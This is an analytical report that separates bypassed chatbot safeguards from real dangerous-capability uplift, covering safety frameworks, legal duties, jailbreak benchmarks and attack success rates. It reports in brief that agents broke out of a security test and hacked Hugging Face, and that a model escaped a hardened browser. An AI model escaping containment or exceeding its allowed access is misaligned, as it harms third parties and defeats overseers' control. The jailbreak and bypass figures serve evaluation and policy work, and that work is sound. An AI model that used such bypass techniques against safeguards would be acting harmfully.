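# Bypassed Safeguards and Dangerous Capability: Two Claims in Outside Reports on AI Models

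## Background: safeguards, dangerous capabilities and safety frameworks

Companies that release AI chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons or breaking into computer systems. Outsiders regularly test whether these refusals can be bypassed and publish what they find. In a typical case, a reporter asks a chatbot how to produce a toxic substance, and the chatbot declines. The reporter tries again in different ways, and eventually the chatbot writes what look like instructions. The newspaper runs the story and blacks out the details.

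The reporter could make two claims based on that exchange. One is that the safeguard failed, since the chatbot answered a question it should have refused. The other is that the model gives dangerous help, meaning that a person who wanted to make the substance would now be closer to making it. Either claim can be true while the other is false, but they are easy to confuse because the same screenshot seems to support both.

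A model's safeguards can fail without the model giving any dangerous help. Its instructions may be wrong, too vague to follow, or accurate but available in any university library. Or they may cover the easy part of the job and leave out the part that defeats most people who try it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary government guidelines, makes the general point that serious harm often takes a chain of tasks and a model helps with only some of them. The rest may require physical infrastructure or a means of distribution, and an attacker may already have tools better suited to the purpose than a chatbot.

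A model can give dangerous help even when all its safeguards work as designed. Much scientific knowledge is dual-use, so the same facts can help a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a pathogen more harmful. No developer blocks all of it, because the model would then be useless to biologists and doctors, so some of what an attacker needs may be in answers the developer allows. A developer may also find in its own tests that a model could give serious help without its safeguards, even though nobody outside has bypassed them. In that case the dangerous capability is real, but there is no bypass for an outsider to report.

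### Safeguards and bypasses

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines a safeguard broadly as a protective measure against harm from an AI system. In discussions of misuse, the word refers more narrowly to any measure that keeps users from obtaining harmful help. Developers use several kinds of safeguards at once, and they act at different times.

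After its initial training, a model has broad abilities but no built-in rules about who may use them for what. Developers add the first safeguard by training it further on examples of requests it should decline and rewarding it for handling such requests well. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company first trained Grok on worked examples that reason through its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a mix of harmless and harmful queries to improve the boundary between them. The harmless queries matter because a model can also refuse too much, for example by turning away someone with an ordinary medical question.

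*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reports that present methods of safety training change a model's surface behaviour but leave its underlying capabilities intact. Someone who gets past a trained refusal can therefore use whatever capability the model has, which may be a great deal or almost none. The refusal doesn't indicate how much. Developers can try to change the capabilities themselves by filtering hazardous material out of the training data or by making a finished model unlearn it. The Forum describes the effects of both as uncertain, because filtering also removes useful science and modest further training may restore what a model has unlearned. For now, developers rely more on measures they apply once a model is in use.

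Classifiers are the main such measure. A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that scores text for signs of a forbidden subject. Developers run classifiers on the user's message, the model's answer, or both. When the score passes a set level, the system can block the exchange, in some designs while the model is still writing its answer. Some developers also use probes, very simple classifiers that work from the model's internal computations instead of its words. Probes take little computation to run and can sometimes detect signs of misuse that the text does not show. Every classifier involves a compromise, because a stricter level catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent questions.

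Monitoring is slower. The developer keeps records of use and later searches them for patterns that a check on single messages would miss, and human reviewers look at the cases that automated systems flag. This raises privacy concerns, because users may not want anyone to keep their conversations. In account enforcement, the developer acts on what monitoring finds by ending a session, restricting or banning an account, or in severe cases going to the police. Some developers also check identities in advance and reserve the riskier versions of a model for people they have vetted.

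A single product can have all of these safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of that nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, lists refusal training, real-time classifiers and account-level enforcement among the measures around OpenAI's GPT-5. This arrangement is called defence-in-depth, a term also used in other fields of engineering. It means using several independent layers, so that if one fails the others still prevent harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before and after release, adds another category in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Besides safeguards that act inside the system and safeguards that control who gets access, it lists maintenance safeguards, which are meant to keep the others effective as people discover new ways around them.

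A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model that gets past one or more safeguards. A reporter who obtained an answer got past the trained refusal and any classifier running at the time, but monitoring may still flag the conversation later, and the reporter may lose the account. Bypasses also differ in reach, from tricks that work on a few requests to techniques that work on nearly all of them. A bypass leaves the safeguards in place for everyone else. But if a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, are stolen or released, whoever holds them may be able to remove the safeguards altogether, which is why Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the security of weights as a separate kind of protection.

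### Uplift and the baseline

Judging whether a model gives dangerous help requires a comparison with what a person could do without it. Uplift is how much the model raises that person's chance of completing a harmful task. The baseline is what the person already has, such as search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and perhaps a knowledgeable friend. A chatbot's answer that matches what a search engine returns in a minute provides almost no uplift, however alarming it looks. Uplift may be large when an answer, even a dull one, gets a beginner past a difficulty that would otherwise have ended the attempt.

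Bengio and colleagues describe the standard test for uplift, called an uplift study, in which researchers compare how people perform a task with an AI model and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. The comparison needs a fixed baseline, but developers choose different ones. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons refers to the tools available in 2021. The choice matters more each year. A new model may add a lot to what a person could do with a 2021 search engine but very little to what they could do with last year's free chatbot.

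Uplift also depends on who is being helped. An experienced chemist may gain nothing from an explanation that a beginner needs, but may save a month with an answer that the beginner cannot use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, sets out the conditions that developers' policies mostly attach to uplift in this area. The users must be non-experts, the help must make it possible to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and the model must provide expert-level instruction with a material effect, which the paper takes to mean both statistically significant and large enough to matter. A single answer in a newspaper falls far short of showing any of this, because it gives only one side of a comparison, for one question, without a person attempting the task.

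### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy took effect that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025.

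Most of these frameworks require stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold. Thresholds generally describe help a model could give a person, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and many are in effect statements about uplift. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Nine also set out conditions under which the developer would hold back a release.

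The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) splits the conditional into two questions that developers answer in order. The first is whether the model has abilities that could enable extreme harm if they released it without additional safeguards. The developer's answer is its threshold determination. If the model has such abilities, the second question is whether the added safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough to go ahead. If the model stays below the threshold, developers may never reach the second question under the framework. Google, for example, deems the risk of such a model acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Google may still train the model to refuse dangerous requests as part of its general safety practice.

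OpenAI documents the two steps separately. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a Capabilities Report, which covers whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers how the company designed its protections and checked that they work. An internal group reviews both before the leadership decides on release. According to its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, *GPT-5.5 Instant* was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so the company applied the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) likewise lists tests of safeguards separately from the dangerous-capability tests that the company's framework requires.

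The reporter's evidence of dangerous help therefore bears on whether the model is over the threshold (the "if" in the conditional), and evidence of a failed safeguard on whether the protections are good enough (the "then"). How much a failed safeguard matters under the framework depends on whether the model is over the threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how safety frameworks now have some legal weight in the European Union and California. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. It was still unclear what counted as a violation when the paper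 was written.

### Who tests from outside, and with what

An outside report is a published test or investigation by someone other than the model's developer. These reports come from journalists, academics, security firms, nonprofit evaluators, government institutes and red-teamers, who look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Competitors publish them too. For example, OpenAI has run jailbreaking tests on Anthropic's Claude models.

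Most of these people test the released product with its safeguards switched on. This is the right way to find out whether the safeguards hold, since an attacker would face the same product, but it makes it harder to find out what the model can do. When a released model gives a poor answer on a dangerous subject, the tester cannot easily tell whether it is unable to give a better one or is withholding it.

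To avoid this problem, developers measure capability inside their laboratories with a helpful-only model, a version of a model without refusal training. Anthropic, for example, tested several helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during its training, alongside versions that had been through safety training. Without refusals, a wrong answer is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

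Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that the public needs test results for a model both with and without its safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. A model may look safe only because it is weak, and the same safeguards might not be enough for a stronger successor. Even if the safeguards test well, the public still needs to know how much harm could follow if someone bypassed them. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the argument, the researchers, from the research group FAR.AI, explain that they had no unrestricted models to test. They instead estimated what each model knew about dangerous chemistry by asking questions mild enough not to trigger its filters.

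According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer may give outside safety researchers a version of a model with reduced refusal training, usually under strict conditions about who may use it. Journalists mostly work from an ordinary account, so they have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish about the model's abilities without its safeguards.

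## What the frameworks promise and which evidence bears on each promise

Developers make two kinds of promise in their safety frameworks. A capability promise covers how the developer will test a model for dangerous abilities and decide whether it has reached a threshold. A safeguard promise covers the protections the developer will have in place if the model has reached one. An outside report shows that a developer broke a promise only if the report's findings contradict what that developer promised, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have promised different things.

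### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is limited to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a High threshold for models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm and a Critical threshold for models that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

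For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could run the whole production process through laboratory equipment without human intervention. In cybersecurity, High includes models that can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could, without human intervention, find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and write working attacks on them.

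OpenAI promises to test any new model that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, and to look for the full ability that an attacker could extract from it. Its testers use a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best tools available. They treat the result as a lower bound, because someone may later get more out of the same model. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but no single score decides whether a model is over the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, the committee of leaders that reviews the Capabilities Report, weighs all the evidence.

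OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the same standard also applies during development. The Safeguards Report must describe the protections, list the ways severe harm could occur, and assess the remaining risk.

OpenAI gives three arguments about malicious users that such a report might include: they can't get harmful help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or only trustworthy people have access. One argument may be enough for a given route to harm, so OpenAI could admit that some bypasses succeed and still keep its promise if its monitoring was good enough. The evidence it proposes to collect includes how common jailbreaks are in real use and how quickly it patches new ones, which implies that it doesn't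 expect to block them all.

When OpenAI announced this version in April 2025, it said the requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice were stronger. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the same month, describes the structure as more sensible than before but objects that the sections on safeguards generally omit the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A breach is therefore hard to prove, because the standard depends on OpenAI's own judgment, and a bypass can make that judgment look poor without contradicting anything the company wrote.

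OpenAI's more definite promise is to check any reasonable evidence it finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, and to review whether they are sufficient. A well-documented bypass of a High model's safeguards is such evidence, and OpenAI would most plainly break the promise by ignoring it.

The change log also records that OpenAI stopped testing safeguards by re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed. A model's refusal of the test questions as written is weak evidence of how it would respond to someone trying to get past its refusals.

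### How OpenAI applied the standard to Astra

OpenAI's first Critical model shows how much room the standard leaves. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was over the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

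The evidence for that conclusion came from capability tests. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that asks models to write attacks on known software flaws. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on that benchmark, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI ran the benchmark tests with the access it gives to vetted defenders, so the results measure the model's capability rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

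The same post contains evidence about safeguards. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Although Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, since refusals were only one layer alongside classifiers, monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

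OpenAI had already published a failure rate for Astra's refusals, so an outsider who gets one more request past them has not contradicted any of this. To challenge the decision to release Astra, the outsider would need to show that the technique also gets past the other layers of safeguards and works well enough to make severe harm a realistic prospect.

The framework was out of date by then. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It also committed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework gives example safeguards only for High. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026 and described the protections it thought necessary in its September post. It is debatable whether a blog post counts as specifying a standard.

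On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the revision was already under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage of use. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by then, so the April 2025 text is still the one to compare its conduct with.

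### Anthropic before and after version 3.0

Anthropic used to tie safeguards more rigidly to capability thresholds. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of capability to a set of required protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) shows that in October 2024, reaching certain thresholds required the company to upgrade to the ASL-3 security and deployment standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels.

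Even then, Anthropic did not promise that nobody would get past its safeguards. Its plans for ASL-3, which it published in October 2024 and described as non-binding, had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks after they happen. With the last layer, the company was planning for some bypasses to succeed.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the rigid link. The current structure appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective July 8. For each threshold, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

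Anthropic's reason for the change is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet. The argument may be right, but the change weakens the position of outsiders. Under the old policy, someone who showed that a model was over a threshold without adequate safeguards could point to a promise to stop. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that clarification does not commit it to pausing.

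Part of the old link remains for biological and chemical weapons. The lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain these weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for these models, including classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic would break this promise if its current classifiers were easier to bypass than the original ones, which an outsider could in principle test.

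The matching recommendation for the industry is to make a strong case that safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". Anthropic expects to do this too, but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. A technique that works once and fails the next day does little to weaken such a case. Developers worry most about universal bypasses partly because a technique that works on many requests for months weakens the case a lot.

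Anthropic's plan and its recommendation for the industry differ more for models that could do the work of the few specialists able to develop new weapons. Anthropic recommends that even well-funded groups should be unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably. For its own part, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying ways to develop such a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. If a well-funded team bypassed the safeguards, Anthropic might therefore have fallen short of its recommendation while still doing everything it had planned.

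Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, in which it has to explain how its models' capabilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another, and why it thinks the remaining risk is justified. The framework now relies largely on these arguments where it used to rely on the fixed rule. An outsider who has found a bypass can check it against what the latest Risk Report assumes about the safeguards, though this is harder than checking whether a required protection exists.

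### Google's Critical Capability Levels

Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When Google announced the third version in September 2025, it said it would review a safety case before externally launching a model that had reached a relevant level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Like OpenAI, Google thus promises to judge the remaining risk, not to stop every bypass. Below the relevant level, Google relies on the model's lack of ability, so a bypass matters to the framework only if the model's answer shows more ability than Google had found. METR cautions that each developer's policy is distinct despite the common elements, so a report may establish a breach of one framework but not of another.

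### Which promise is in question

The table sets out what an outside report can challenge, taking the developer's threshold determination as correct.

| | No safeguard bypassed | Safeguard bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold not reached** | No promise is in question. The framework's extra safeguards are not yet due. | The conditional safeguard promise is not in question. The user may have broken the usage policy, and the developer may have made a false public claim about its protections. |
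| **Threshold reached** | The safeguard promise applies. The developer must have the promised protections in place and evidence that they work. | The adequacy of the safeguards is in question. Whether the developer broke its promise depends on the standard it set. |

In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a model that had no effective safeguard but posed no great danger. He said on the ChinaTalk podcast that Anthropic had tested whether a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find elsewhere. He called its performance about the worst of any model Anthropic had tested, because nothing blocked the answers. But he also said he did not think the models available then were literally dangerous in this way, although they might become so later that year or the next.

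Amodei was talking about a competitor's product, and Anthropic's policy does not bind DeepSeek, but his remarks are useful because he distinguished between the two claims. OpenAI took a similar view of its own models that April, writing that even the most advanced, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. On that assessment, jailbreaking one of them could not have broken OpenAI's conditional promise. By February 2026, however, OpenAI was treating its recent models as High in biology.

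A bypass below the threshold can still be serious. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm starts at thousands of casualties, and the company has other safety measures for lesser harms. A chatbot that helped someone poison one person would have failed badly, but the Preparedness Framework would not cover that failure. A company that had advertised the chatbot as unable to give such help would also have misled the public.

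Above the threshold, an outsider can challenge a developer by arguing that a promised safeguard is missing, without having to bypass one. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported the group's complaint that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework requires against misalignment, in which the model itself acts deceptively or sabotages safety work. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

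The text gives each side some support. In the row for High cyber capability, OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk but not when listing the requirements, which include safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment. This favours the Midas Project. But that requirement covers use inside the company, and in a separate table OpenAI asks for a misalignment report when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability, which fits OpenAI's reading. The dispute was not about whether anyone could jailbreak the model.

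The table assumes that the developer classified its model correctly. Evidence of uplift in a model declared below the threshold calls that classification into question. If the finding is sound and the help is as serious as the threshold describes, the model belongs in the lower row, and the safeguard promise has applied all along. Testers may have had to bypass safeguards to get this evidence, but the reason to reclassify the model is the uplift.

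Developers' own statements give outsiders some reason to check whether models can do more than reported. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, so a model may be able to do more than its testers found. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its capability tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. If an outside team used better techniques and found a much greater ability, that would be evidence against the capability promise even if every refusal and classifier had worked.

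### Why the classification can matter in law

The Midas Project's complaint had legal force because of SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. It lets them define their own thresholds, so their wording affects what counts as a violation. As Fortune notes, the law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which could protect a company that interpreted an ambiguous sentence in its own favour.

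Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to implementing the framework they write, and to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic (large-scale) risks to be acceptable. A bypass could undermine that judgment if it revealed that the remaining risk was much higher than the developer had assumed. As with the voluntary frameworks, a developer can comply without stopping every bypass.

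A company's best-known framework may not be the one it uses to meet its legal duties. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, as its framework under the California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. This document overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but has a much lower threshold for harm, since it covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A report about a plausible attack on that scale could bear on OpenAI's legal duties and still fall far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. Anthropic likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents.

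OpenAI lists notification from the press among the ways it may learn of a possible safety incident. Its staff then investigate and determine whether the law requires the company to report the incident to the authorities. A newspaper that bypasses a safeguard can therefore prompt OpenAI to investigate without having shown that the company violated anything.

A developer can be sued over its public safety claims even when the suit does not rest on a framework. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after agents running on its models broke out of a security test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state relied on consumer protection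 and public nuisance law, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour and alleged consumer safety violations*. The case concerns what models did during testing rather than users who got past refusals, and the state has yet to prove its allegations. But a developer that promoted safeguards it knew to be weak could face a similar consumer protection claim, whether or not its model had reached a threshold.

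## What a bypassed safeguard shows

An outsider who gets an answer to a dangerous question has evidence only that this version of the model, with these safeguards running on this date, answered this kind of request in this share of attempts. News reports tend to shorten this to "the chatbot can be jailbroken", which is true of most chatbots and leaves out the details readers need to judge how bad the failure was.

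The date matters because developers patch bypasses. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which makes the case for its protections against misuse for CBRN weapons, Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a bypass. In a test on old red-teaming data, training a classifier on variations of the attacks from the first half of the exercise reduced the share of second-half attacks it let through from 11% to 0.53%.

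What a bypass shows also depends on which safeguards were running. OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute switch off some protections during testing so that testers could look for weaknesses in one component at a time. A success under those conditions doesn't show that an ordinary user could get the same answer. Suppose a model's trained refusals miss 8% of attacks and a classifier misses 10%. If the two fail independently, only 0.8% of attacks get past both. But a technique that gets past one may also get past the other, so the true figure could be close to 8%, and finding it requires testing the whole system.

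How long a bypass takes can depend more on the kind of request than on the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, the head of the institute's red team said that a bypass took about ten minutes for requests outside the categories that developers had worked hardest to protect, and far longer for requests inside them. This is why a model can do very well in its developer's published tests and still produce toxic text for someone on social media a few hours after release.

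### Four events that look alike

In a bypass, the user gets an answer that the safeguards would have blocked if the user had asked for it plainly. To show a bypass, a tester has to ask plainly too. If the model answers the plain request, it has failed to refuse, and the tester has not bypassed anything. Such failures are quite common. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes some malicious requests that models answered directly, even in categories with safeguards. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, similarly notes that ordinary conversation was often enough in tests that the firm Alice ran in February 2026. A failure to refuse can be worse than a bypass, because it takes no skill to exploit. It also needs a different fix, since the developer has to extend the safeguard to cover the request.

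Sometimes a model answers a question that the developer never meant to block. Before release, Anthropic ran its ASL-3 classifiers on two sets of test questions that researchers use to measure hazardous knowledge. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of one set and 72.3% of the other. Anthropic had not expected 100%, because both sets leave out the most dangerous questions. The classifiers blocked every question from Anthropic's own trial about planning an attack. If an outsider had reported that a third of the questions in one of the standard sets got through, the classifiers would still have been working as intended.

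Cybersecurity has more of these cases, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. Its classifiers should block prohibited requests, such as for ransomware, and high-risk dual-use ones, such as for help with hacking. Anthropic has published a list of the harms it did and did not design the classifiers to prevent, so a tester can check a result against it. The list can change between versions. Anthropic allows Claude Fable 5.1 to do some vulnerability discovery as an exception to the stricter rules for Fable 5, so an answer that shows a bypass in Fable 5 might be intended behaviour in Fable 5.1.

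Monitoring may catch an answer after the user has received it, and a tester usually doesn't learn whether the system flagged it. Catching an answer this late helps little if the user needed only one, but it helps much more against someone who has to return many times.

### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that got past the safeguard. People often read a low rate as a sign of safety, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

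1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts and each has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguard, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
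| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a model always answers 5 requests out of 100 and never answers the other 95. The success rate is also 5%, but someone who needs one of the 95 will fail however often they ask. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, while one who loses their account after ten attempts won't be able to make fifty.

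A success rate also combines bypasses with plain failures to refuse, unless the tester measures the two separately. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, designed a test to do this. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), first as written and then reworked with known bypass techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. With only the higher figure, a reader would have attributed all the unsafe answers to the attacks.

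The difference was larger for weapons capable of mass harm, where unsafe answers rose from 3.65% without attacks to 17.85% with them. The models mostly refused plain requests in that category, so the attacks caused most of the unsafe answers in the second figure. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. The models may have recognised the attacks, or they may not have understood the reworked requests.

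Even the 17.85% can include answers that give no dangerous help. Under the MLCommons rules, an answer in this category is unsafe if it gives actionable help or treats the harmful act as acceptable. Some other researchers count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, some require a serious attempt at the task, and some require an answer that achieves the harmful goal. Maple and colleagues give these differences as one reason they sometimes failed to reproduce published success rates.

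The results also depend on the judge's accuracy. MLCommons used an automated judge and compared it with human labels on a separate set of answers, where the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had wrongly flagged safe answers that often on the benchmark itself, it would have reported at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe, even for perfectly safe models. The overall results are half that or less, so the judge must have made this mistake much less often on the benchmark, and readers can't use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. The comparison between plain and reworked requests is probably more reliable than either rate alone.

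### Conversations instead of single messages

The MLCommons test allows the attacker one message. Conley and Chang (2026), who work for the network equipment company Cisco, also let the attacker continue the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, they tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table gives the success rates for six of the models.

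| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

A model's result on single prompts was a poor predictor of its result in conversation. GPT-5.4 did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often over several turns. All three Amazon models moved in the opposite direction. The two tests appear to have used different sets of prompts, so the longer conversations may not explain the whole gap between the columns.

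These rates are weak evidence about weapons. Conley and Chang included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and they deliberately chose difficult prompts in some sensitive areas. For most categories they made only about five multi-turn attempts per model, too few to compare models on any one subject. They also tested the models without the filters that companies add to their products, and they did not re-check the labels marking each attempt as a success or failure. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells AI Defense, a security product for AI systems, and hosts its public ranking of models on that product's website.

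Press reports can omit these qualifications. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The full headline adds that attack success rates "hit 88%". That matches the highest figure in Cisco's May study, which was for Grok with reasoning off, across all subjects tested. If the 88% comes from that study, it isn't a success rate for questions about biological weapons, or for any of the three chatbots in the story.

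Two success rates are comparable only if each tester states how many attempts and turns the attacker had, which requests they used and how they chose them, which safeguards were on, and who judged success by what definition. Anthropic reported a 5.4% success rate for automated cyber attacks on Fable 5, against 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The Fable 5 rate does not by itself show weaker safeguards than the 2.19% in Cisco's table for Opus 4.5. According to SC Media, the attacks on Fable 5 ran across 400 turns, and most of the tasks were simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic added that it had not yet seen a successful bypass on more complex and realistic tasks.

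### Universal and narrow bypasses

A universal bypass is a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow bypass works on few. Testers set different thresholds for calling a bypass universal. FAR.AI requires it to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while Anthropic, in a public challenge, asked for answers to all eight of its questions. By FAR.AI's definition, an attacker with a universal bypass could still be missing nearly a quarter of the answers, possibly including the most important one.

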